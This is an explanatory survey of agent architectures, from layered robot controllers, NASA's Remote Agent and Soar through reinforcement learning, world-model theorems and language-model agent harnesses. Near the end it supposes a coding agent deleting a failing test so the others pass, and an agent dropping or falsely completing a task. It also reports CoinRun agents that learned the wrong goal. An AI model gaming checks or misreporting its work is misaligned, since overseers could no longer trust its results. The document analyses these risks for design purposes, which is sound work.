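At a robot contest in 1993, a robot named Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map but didn't know where it was starting from. The controller followed the walls, the sequencer recorded each turn, and the deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one location fitted. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby because it had no sensor to detect it. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days. The deliberator used only simple exhaustive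 searches, and Gat considers this the design's main attraction, because a good sequencer lets a very basic planner control a real robot. But a small maze with an accurate map doesn't test how well the design works when the world changes during planning.

In Gat's architecture, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls when the planner runs. In 3T, a related design, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out.

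### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA tested a similar combination on Deep Space 1, a probe in flight. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the system's three main components: a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. The executive did the work of Gat's sequencer and used ESL, a language developed from one of Gat's sequencers. The probe's existing flight software still handled real-time control.

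Ground controllers gave Remote Agent goals rather than the detailed lists of timed commands they normally send a spacecraft. The goals included spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner worked out the necessary tasks, including which asteroids to photograph and when to turn the probe towards them, and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan. The executive broke the tasks down into commands and checked that their effects lasted. For example, if the camera went off when it was supposed to be on, the executive would try to turn it on again.

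Livingstone compared the sensor readings with what its model of the spacecraft predicted. When they differed, it identified the most likely fault and suggested a repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby mode and had the planner generate a new one. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the software would wait for help from Earth if the problem was too serious to handle this way.

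Planning this slow was acceptable because the probe could wait safely in standby. A car on a motorway cannot do that, so its lower layers would have to do much more while the planner worked.

The experiment began on 17 May. Remote Agent planned its tasks, made a new plan after engineers simulated a fault in a camera switch, and started the engine. The next morning, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't ordered the engine to stop. The spacecraft was healthy, but two of the executive's threads (parts of a program that run side by side) were each waiting for a signal from the other.

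Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the error had the same form as one they had found elsewhere in the executive two years earlier. In the earlier case, a thread checked for changes and, if it found none, slept until the next signal. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the thread missed the signal and kept waiting. The fix was to prevent interruptions between the two steps. This is a small example of the problem of calculative rationality, because the thread acted on a conclusion that had been true when it checked but no longer was.

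The error depended on very unlikely timing and hadn't appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The team wrote a repair, but the mission managers thought it had been tested too little to install and that the error was unlikely to recur. The team also prepared a new six-hour test overnight to cover the remaining objectives, and ran it on the Friday. During that test, a message about the engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong. The mistake was harmless, and Remote Agent met all its test objectives.

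The experiment showed that this kind of design could control a real spacecraft, but two short runs provide little evidence of its long-term reliability. Both faults were in the coordination between parts of the software, not in the reasoning about what to do. However, analysis before the flight had shown that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5 per cent of possible starting times.

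### Soar: planning only when the rules run out

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, uses a single mechanism both to react quickly and to plan ahead. *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* counts it among the dominant approaches, alongside layered and BDI designs. Müller and Pischel describe it as a behaviour-based component that can call a planner.

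Soar stores its long-term knowledge mainly as if-then rules, and all the rules that match the current situation fire at the same time. Some propose possible actions, and others express preferences between them. If the preferences clearly favor one action, Soar selects it without planning. But suppose Soar is driving a car behind a slower one, and its rules propose both overtaking and following, with no preference for either. Soar has reached an impasse, so it sets up a subgoal of choosing between the two. It works on the subgoal with the same kind of rules, for example by simulating each action to predict its outcome.

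Rules about the original situation can still fire during this process. If the slower car turns off the road, the impasse disappears and Soar abandons the subgoal. If Soar reaches a decision, it can store the result as a new rule and respond immediately the next time it meets a similar situation.

This avoids the need to reconcile separate layers, but Soar reaches an impasse whenever its rules don't settle what to do, even if there is no time to think. A car with one second to choose between braking and swerving has too little time to simulate both, so the designer has to supply a rule that favours one of them or allows an arbitrary choice. Ferguson makes the related objection that other architectures that use one mechanism for everything need an explicit way to decide when to stop deliberating and act.

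### The objection that layered designs lack a clear meaning

Wooldridge accepts that layered designs are a practical solution, but objects that they lack the clear semantics of logic-based agents, whose beliefs are all statements in one database. A layered agent's beliefs are much harder to state. For example, when a censor hides an obstacle from the reactive layer of Ferguson's car, the planning layer may still perceive it, so there is no simple answer to whether the car believes the obstacle is there. This makes a claim such as "the car never drives towards something it believes is an obstacle" difficult to formulate and even harder to prove.

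Fischer and colleagues responded to this kind of criticism by redesigning InteRRaP around three functions:

$$\begin{aligned}
BR &: P \times B \to B \\
SG &: B \times G \to G \\
PS &: B \times G \times I \to I
\end{aligned}$$

Here $P$ stands for percepts, $B$ for beliefs, $G$ for goals and $I$ for intentions. $BR$ revises the beliefs, $SG$ recognises situations and activates goals, and $PS$ plans and schedules. Each layer has its own versions of these functions. For example, $PS$ links a situation directly to a ready-made response in the behaviour layer, but involves negotiation in the cooperation layer. Fischer and colleagues prove that their method of belief revision for the world model always finishes, and that it keeps the beliefs consistent in a limited sense if they were consistent to begin with. The proof doesn't establish how the layers will behave together.

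Gat gives a more practical reply, that three-layer designs come from observing which algorithms work on robots rather than from a theory. Some useful algorithms are fast and need almost no memory, others are slow because they search, and the rest fall in between. Gat says a planner fast enough for its environment could go in the controller, which would essentially bring back the old method of sensing, planning and acting. Nobody had built a planner that fast for realistic environments.

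Engineers can also analyse the interactions that worry them most without a theory of the whole agent. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of Remote Agent's executive to a 500-line model and used a program called SPIN to check the different orders in which its threads could run. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks and checking it took about one. They found five errors, including the one that resembled the fault that stopped the experiment in flight in 1999. But the model covered only some of the executive's core services, and the 1999 fault was in a part they hadn't modelled.

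## What changes when an agent learns how to act?

PRS's designers wrote its plans by hand, and Ferguson had to foresee which of a car's control layers would conflict. A learning agent works out some of this from experience, so its designer doesn't have to specify the right action for every situation.

Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts agents into five designs, which a delivery robot can illustrate:

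| Design | How it chooses actions | A delivery robot of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | By rules about the current percept | Stops when something is in front of it |
| Model-based reflex | By rules that also use a stored picture of what it can't see | Avoids a gate that it found locked earlier |
| Goal-based | By looking for actions that lead to a goal | Plans a route to number 12 |
| Utility-based | By weighing how good and how likely each outcome is | Takes a longer route that is less likely to flood |
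| Learning | By any of these methods, improved by experience | Finds out which routes flood |

Any of the other four designs can include learning. The part that chooses actions, which was previously the whole agent, becomes the "performance element". A "critic" evaluates the results, a "learning element" uses that feedback to change the performance element, and a "problem generator" suggests unfamiliar actions from which the agent may learn something.

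### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the critic's judgment is a number called the reward, which the agent receives after each action. The usual model is the Markov decision process, here with states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and rewards $r$. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted reward

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

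where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot's battery is either charged or low. When charged, the robot delivers two parcels an hour, and there is an even chance each hour that the battery runs low. When low, it can either deliver one parcel an hour indefinitely on its solar panel or spend an hour recharging. The reward is the number of parcels delivered, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the robot always recharges when low, the values of the two states are given by

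$$\begin{aligned}
V(charged) &= 2 + 0.9\,[0.5\,V(charged) + 0.5\,V(low)] \\
V(low) &= 0 + 0.9\,V(charged)
\end{aligned}$$

The solution is about 13.8 for *charged* and 12.4 for *low*. A robot that never recharges gets $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ from the low state, so recharging is better. But if $\gamma$ is 0.5, recharging is worth 1.6 and never recharging is worth 2. The best policy changes at $\gamma = 2/3$, so $\gamma$ is part of the objective.

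A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities in advance. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the entry moves towards the latest result. With enough experience, the entries for the low state approach 12.4 for recharging and 12.2 for delivering. The robot then only has to look up the larger number, which takes almost no time. In bigger worlds, a neural network usually replaces the table.

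### Learning a model as well

Q-learning is "model-free", because it never predicts the next state. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and uses it to plan. (*World model* has other meanings too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use it for video generators and learned simulators.)

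A model is useful when the objective changes. If the company starts charging the robot for electricity, a model-based robot can recalculate its policy using its existing model of the battery, while a Q-learner has to revise its estimates through new experience. But the model may be wrong, and the robot can end up choosing a plan that looks good only because of the model's errors. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the success of these methods depends on whether the model captures what matters for the decision.

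Dyna, a family of architectures, combines the two approaches. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. In the version based on Q-learning, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It looks up an action in its table and takes it, occasionally trying a different one.
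2. It uses the result to update the table.
3. It records the result in its model.
4. It picks several earlier situations, predicts from the model what would happen in each, and updates the table as if it really had happened.

Suppose the robot recharges once before it has learned the value of a charged battery. The entry for recharging stays at zero because recharging delivers no parcels. The robot then discovers that it can deliver two parcels an hour when charged. A purely model-free learner can't use this to revise that entry until it recharges again, which it may put off because delivering on a low battery brings an immediate reward. Dyna can replay the earlier recharge in its model and raise the entry without the robot having to recharge again.

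*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes an architecture in which no planning comes between perception and action. This avoids the main difficulty of layered designs, which need rules to decide whether the planner or the reactive layer is in control. Dyna's planner only improves the table that the reactive part uses, so slow planning delays improvements but not actions. *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* adds that the actions will eventually be optimal, however much search this requires. In a dynamic environment, they may become optimal too late to be useful.

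Sutton found Dyna easy to adapt to changing environments. If the charger breaks, one failed attempt to use it can correct the model, and planning then updates the affected entries in the table. The agent has more trouble noticing an improvement somewhere it never goes. A robot won't find a faster charger on another street unless it sometimes tries actions that look unpromising. Russell and Norvig's problem generator suggests such actions.

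### When the agent learns the wrong goal

The designer of a learning agent expresses the design objectives through the reward, and a badly chosen reward can lead the agent to learn the wrong behavior. A robot rewarded for every parcel it drops on a doorstep might learn to leave every parcel on the nearest doorstep. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that accurately reflects what the designer wants.

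A well-documented example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the enemies but ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "reach the end" had led to the same behaviour, so agents earned the same reward whichever goal they learned.

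This can be hard to see from the score alone. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still got the relocated coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that keeps moving right will pick up many coins because they are in its way.

More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level during training. The resulting agent could collect coins anywhere in a level. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove. In a more complicated task, the designer may not notice that two goals always coincide in training.

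This complicates Wooldridge's definition of an agent, which refers to a system's design objectives. The CoinRun agent acts skillfully and without help, but it doesn't do what its designers wanted. Designers can read a hand-written agent's goal in its program, but to find out what goal a learned agent has, they have to test it in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behavior.

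### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Dyna learns a model of its environment because its designer included a component for doing so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can acquire a model without such a component. If the agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains a model of its environment, and an outsider can recover that model from what the agent would do.

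The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't act randomly. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal may offer a choice between sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible:

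$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

The policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In words, the recovered model must become more accurate as the agent gets better at its goals or can achieve longer ones.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the delivery robot's battery is to run low during an hour of deliveries. We give the robot a goal that depends on its first action and on how often the battery runs low in 20 such hours, each starting with a full charge. If the robot starts by delivering, it succeeds if the battery runs low at most $k$ times. If it starts by recharging, it succeeds if the battery runs low more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 0, recharging first is almost certain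 to succeed, and when $k$ is 20, delivering first is. Because the true probability is 0.5, an optimal robot switches from recharging first to delivering first at $k = 10$, and $10/20$ gives the probability.

Each hour adds two subgoals and the first action adds one, so this goal has a depth of 41. For a probability of 0.5, the maximum errors are:

| Depth of goals | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
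|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

So even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must have a fairly accurate model. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down, the bound on the model's error at a depth of 41 and $\delta = 0.1$ is 2.3 percentage points, so the model could put that chance at zero.

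Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was now the depth at which the agent did well on average.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even an optimal policy for goals at the next step places no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It would make the same choice whether two actions had a 51 and 50 per cent chance of working or a 99 and 1 per cent chance.

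### Can an agent act well without a model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents. This counts against Brooks's hope that all intelligent behaviour could come from using the world as its own model. But it doesn't show that his robots needed models, because each had a narrow range of tasks. It also doesn't require an explicit map that the agent consults before acting. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information a model would hold, but Richens and colleagues add that the agent might not use it for planning.

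An agent with one objective needs much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first, learning the optimal policy for a single reward provides exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities with any precision.

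A model-free learner's table can contain more than its choices reveal. In the battery example, we can put the learned values back into the equation for delivering when charged:

$$13.8 = 2 + 0.9\,[p \times 12.4 + (1-p) \times 13.8]$$

Solving this with the unrounded values gives $p = 0.5$, the chance that the battery runs low, even though Q-learning never estimated it. A third possible next state would leave two unknowns and only one equation, so we would need the values for a second goal.

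Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turn this idea into a general method. They prove that values for one goal are typically enough in a finite world without chance, but that random worlds generally require values for many goals. In practice, a few goals can still yield a useful model. The researchers trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach four positions and extracted its implicit model. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, which had never been among the arm's goals.

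### Objections and extensions

The most serious doubt about the theorem concerns its goals, which Harwood and colleagues find unnatural. Few people, for example, would ask a robot to run its battery down more than ten times in 20 hours. That goal is close to a direct question about the probability, so it isn't surprising that an agent that handles such goals well must have the answer.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe the state. In the second case, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent only has to work out at the start which option is more likely. After its first action, it can achieve the test goals by moving at random. Cifuentes acknowledges that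 the result might fail if goals referred to what the agent observes.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and concludes that the only knowledge it must have is what its goals test. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) likewise prove that agents able to carry out a range of instructions must have partial models of the world. In their tabletop robot tasks, a search that considered only feasible actions, such as picking up a block within reach, earned higher rewards than one that used a full model.

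In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. They prove that an imperfect agent will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate once goals are deep enough. The proof covers only agents whose choices depend on just the current state and goal, so it might not hold for an agent that remembers its progress. They propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time instead. Their main algorithm takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a known world but can't discover an unknown one.

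The theorem's biggest gap for agents in dynamic environments is probably its treatment of time. It assumes that transition probabilities never change, puts no limit on how long the agent takes to choose an action, and sets no deadline for "eventually" goals. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might make the extension to partly hidden worlds false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. A robot that must deliver a parcel by noon faces this kind of penalty.

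## How is a language-model agent built, and which older designs does it resemble?

A language model gets its abilities from training, much as a Q-learner gets its table of values, but on its own it only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of agent as a language model plus a harness.

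### One run of the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a calendar program. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: general instructions, the developer's request and a description of each tool. Here the tools can read a file, edit a file and run the tests. The model can't do any of these things itself. It writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and the harness executes it. A run might go like this:

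| Step | The model outputs | The harness | New text in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the tests | Runs them | One failure: adding a year to 29 February causes an error |
| 2 | A call to read the date file | Opens it | The function's code |
| 3 | An edit that turns every February date into 28 February | Checks that the agent may change this file, then saves the edit | A confirmation |
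| 4 | A call to run the tests | Runs them | The old error has gone, but 10 February now becomes 28 February |
| 5 | An edit that changes the date only if the new year has no 29 February | Saves it | A confirmation |
| 6 | A call to run the tests | Runs them | All tests pass |
| 7 | A message to the developer | Stops the loop | The message |

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness adds each tool call and its result to the context and sends the whole context again. In Wooldridge's notation, the context is the agent's internal state, the harness supplies the function $next$, and the model supplies $action$. The loop is also why the agent got the fix right. A program that asked the model for a fix only once would have delivered the edit from step 3, with its new bug.

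OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent, repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. That message may report success or ask a question. The stopping rule depends on the form of the output, so the loop would also have stopped if the model had written its message after step 3. Designers often limit the number of steps too, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, first published in December 2024).

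Shi's *Codex source dive agentic loop* gives the basic loop in six lines of code, then lists what Codex needs around it, which is where most of the engineering is. The harness has to handle users sending new messages or cancelling the task while the agent is working, enforce permissions, recover interrupted sessions, and shorten the context when it gets too long.

### ReAct

The loop goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. Researchers had already prompted language models to reason in writing before answering, and had separately used them to choose actions. ReAct has one model do both in turn. At time $t$ the agent has the context

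$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

which consists of its observations and actions so far, and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ picks the next action. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from $\mathcal{L}$ is a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the context and so can affect later actions.

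In one example, an agent in a text-based household game looks for a pepper shaker. Without thoughts, it doesn't register that the shaker isn't in the sink and keeps trying actions that can't work. When it generates thoughts, it lists likely places, checks them one by one and tracks its progress.

Yao and colleagues used the model PaLM-540B without training it further. They showed it a few worked examples and gave it three actions on Wikipedia: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two passages, and on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

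| Method | HotpotQA, correct answers | FEVER, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct combined with reasoning only | 35.1% | 64.6% |

ReAct beat acting alone by only about two points, and on HotpotQA it did worse than reasoning alone. The best results came from switching between ReAct and reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, for instance, an agent that had no answer after seven steps fell back on the most common of several answers produced by reasoning alone. In samples of failures that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47 per cent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16 per cent for reasoning alone. These errors included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and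 actions.

ReAct did better on tasks that require many actions. Given only one or two examples, it beat agents trained by imitation or reward by 34 percentage points in the household game and 10 in a simulated web shop. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in the household game to how closely the examples resembled the task. It found that mixing thoughts with actions made no difference in that game, and that small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance.

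This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for the loop. The calendar agent had no worked examples to copy. The test result in step 4 kept it from failing, and it could get that result only by acting.

### What later systems add

Today's agents no longer depend on examples to make them think first. In the scheme that Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use to describe them, the model produces a stretch of reasoning $Z_t$ from its memory $M_t$ and latest observation $O_t$, and then an action $A_t$ that depends on the reasoning:

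$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t) \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers can often choose how much reasoning to allow, but the agent may not keep that reasoning. According to *The Secret Sauce of the Codex Agent Loop* (2026), a third-party summary of OpenAI's post, Codex keeps it through a chain of tool calls and drops it when the user sends the next request. The agent's reason for a choice may then be lost unless the model also wrote it in a message or a file.

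Long runs create a problem of length. Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over $n$ calls, the model has to process

$$5000n + 500n(n-1)$$

tokens, which is 95,000 for ten calls and 5.45 million for a hundred. Storing intermediate results can make the repeated part cheaper, but the context still grows, and a model accepts only so much. When the context is full, Codex replaces the history with a compressed version and carries on. Any compression can lose something that matters later, such as the developer's remark in the first message that other programs rely on the date function's name.

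Other information stays outside the context until the agent needs it. Codex stores each conversation in a database so a user can resume it, return to an earlier point or branch off from it (Vaughan, 2026, *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail*). Some agents also write notes for future tasks. After a failed attempt in a household game, an agent called Reflexion can record that the kitchen has no dishwasher, and the note goes into the context on the next attempt.

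Teams of agents divide the context as well as the work. A lead agent might assign one worker to find every use of the date function and another to check the documentation. Each worker starts with a fresh context and returns only its findings. The lead agent then has less to process, but it can't use a clue that a worker leaves out.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the programmer's code fixes the order in which models and tools run. In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. A workflow for fixing failing tests might run the tests, send the failure and the relevant file to a model, apply the suggested edit and run the tests again, always in that order. If the tests still failed, it would notify a person.

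This design is cheaper and more predictable than an agent, and it would probably fix the calendar program. It would fail if the cause lay in a file that the code never sent to the model, whereas an agent could look for that file itself. Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works, partly because an agent's errors can compound. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected mistake, only 37 per cent of 100-step runs would be free of them. Feedback from tests improves those odds by letting the agent correct its mistakes.

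The definitions do not cleanly separate workflows from agents. In one design that Anthropic lists as a workflow, a central model decides on the subtasks and hands them to other models, so it directs a good part of the process. Arunkumar and colleagues report a shift towards systems in which developers specify the permitted stages and transitions while the model makes the local decisions. These systems resemble the Procedural Reasoning System, with its hand-written plans.

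### The vocabulary of cognitive architectures

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, propose a common description for these designs, which they call CoALA. They start from production systems, the family of rule-based programs that includes Soar. A production rule can rewrite one string of symbols as another, and a language model does something similar when it extends a prompt $X$ with a continuation $Y$:

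$$X \to X\,Y$$

The model assigns a probability to each possible $Y$, so it works like an enormous set of rules from which the program draws at random. People can read Soar's rules one at a time, unlike a model's weights. But nobody has to write the weights by hand, and they cover far more situations.

CoALA divides an agent's memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision. Episodic memory records past events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds know-how, both in the model's weights and in the agent's code. External actions affect the environment, while internal actions retrieve something from long-term memory, reason about what is in working memory, or store something for later. In each cycle the agent proposes actions, may evaluate them, selects one and carries it out.

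This makes it easy to compare agents that look different. SayCan, a kitchen robot, has a fixed list of 551 skills and no internal actions. It scores each skill by combining the language model's estimate of how useful it would be with a learned estimate of whether it would work. ReAct adds reasoning, but proposes a single action and takes it without evaluating alternatives. Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, writes programs for new skills and saves those that work. Its program for fighting a zombie, for example, can call an earlier one for making a sword. Sumers and colleagues consider this kind of learning riskier than storing facts, because new code can contain bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

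The calendar agent has working memory and procedural memory, and it reasons and acts much like ReAct. CoALA describes this accurately, but parts that fit the same description don't necessarily do the same job. For example, Soar and a coding agent both have a working memory, but a tie between proposed actions automatically creates a subgoal only in Soar.

### Where would beliefs and intentions go?

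Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model onto language-model agents. Beliefs become the agent's memory, desires become goals and constraints, and intentions become active plans and tool calls. We can extend this to the other parts of the older designs:

| Older component | Nearest counterpart | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The context, stored notes and the model's weights | Nothing ensures that they agree |
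| Goals | The developer's instructions and the user's request | The model usually has to settle conflicts by interpreting the text |
| Intentions | A written plan or task list | The harness usually treats it as text like any other |
| Plan library | Saved skills and procedures | Many are advice that the model may ignore |
| Reconsideration rule | None in the basic loop | The model can change its plan at any call |
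| Layers | Checks in the harness, with the model above them | The checks can block an action but seldom choose one |

A language-model agent's beliefs resemble those of older designs less than they seem to. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that people can add a fact to an older knowledge-based system's database, where it stays. If someone tells a language model that the calendar program has moved to a new folder, the model can use that information only when the sentence is in its context. The weights don't change, and no belief revision function removes an old note that gives the previous location.

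The basic loop has no rule for when to reconsider a plan, such as Schut and Wooldridge's separate test of whether thinking again is worth the time. Because the harness calls the model after every result, the loop resembles the cautious agent that makes a new plan after every step. Each call lets the model reconsider, but it may continue the plan in its context without weighing any alternative, and the harness can't detect which it did.

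Nowaczyk would add the missing parts to the harness. Once the agent adopts a plan, the harness carries it out step by step unless a defined trigger occurs, such as new evidence or a failed precondition. In his example, an agent looks after the batteries of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a model suggests a cause and a response. Other components check and simulate the suggestion, and a supervisor then either permits a reversible cut in power or stops and calls a person. This is a familiar layered architecture. The example shows where each part would go but doesn't test how well the parts work.

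### Why a task list is not a commitment

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, examined how much of the older designs carried over into language agents. They compared ten architectures, including Soar and BDI, with eight general frameworks and 42 specialised systems available by 26 July 2026. For each mechanism, they asked what information it uses, what triggers it and what then changes. They graded the modern versions on a scale that runs from similar ideas, through explicit records and then triggers that actually control what the system does, to control that improves with experience.

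Researchers have kept or reinvented much of the older designs. Memory, tools, saved states and message passing are widely available. Some specialised systems learn what to remember, or choose a remedy according to the type of error. GraSP is a strong modern counterpart to plan libraries. It checks the conditions before and after each step of a skill, tries a limited repair if a check fails, and makes a new plan if the repair fails too.

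Fan and Lan found no modern system that links such mechanisms together the way the older designs did. Modern systems have versions of most of the steps by which Soar resolves an impasse and learns from it, for example, but none of those reviewed connects them all. Fan and Lan attribute this partly to frameworks that split memory, tools and evaluation among independent components, so that no single component controls the rest.

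Commitment has the same gap. Many agents keep a task list with items such as "make the leap-year test pass". Fan and Lan don't count such an item as an intention in the BDI sense unless the system also records why the item is there and what would release the agent from it. If the agent learns halfway through that the company is about to retire the calendar program, it might carry on, delete the item or mark it as done. A harness that only stores the list handles all three as edits to a file.

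A fuller record would include the reason for the task (a customer reported the bug) and the events that end it (the test passes, the developer cancels, or the program goes out of use). Fan and Lan would then separate what the model suggests from what the system does:

$$p_t = \text{LLM}(w_t, i_t, q_t) \qquad a_t = G(x_t, p_t)$$

The model makes a proposal $p_t$ from the working context $w_t$, the current intention $i_t$ and any failure it is recovering from, $q_t$. A governor $G$ in the harness compares the proposal with the system's whole recorded state $x_t$ and authorises an action $a_t$. The model can propose dropping the task but can't drop it by rewriting the list.

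A coding agent could still cheat by deleting the failing test so that all the others pass, like Cohen and Levesque's robot with the beer bottle. To rule this out, the record would also have to specify which means are acceptable.

Fan and Lan's point is about authority, and a model's own notes have none because the model is free to ignore them. A good enough model might still not need a governor, since it would behave like a committed agent if it wrote the reason and the release conditions in its notes and then followed them. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, does describe agents as persistent in working towards a goal. Fan and Lan's review gives good reason to think that agents usually lack a governor, but not that they would do better with one. Fan and Lan have run no experiment to find out, and their grades are provisional because only one person assigned them.

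### Joining a BDI interpreter to a language model

Some researchers keep the BDI program and give the language model a smaller job. Such programs often use AgentSpeak, a language that Rao developed for BDI agents. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) sets out the general form of a plan in it, which for the calendar agent could look like this:

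```
+!test_passes :
    failure_reproduced & may_edit_file
    <- find_cause; edit_file; run_tests.
```

The first line names the goal, the second gives the conditions and the third lists the actions. The interpreter considers the plan only if the agent has the goal and believes that both conditions hold. Jason, a well-known interpreter for the language, also updates the agent's beliefs from its percepts. The interpreter checks `may_edit_file` regardless of what a language model outputs, but the same rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it.

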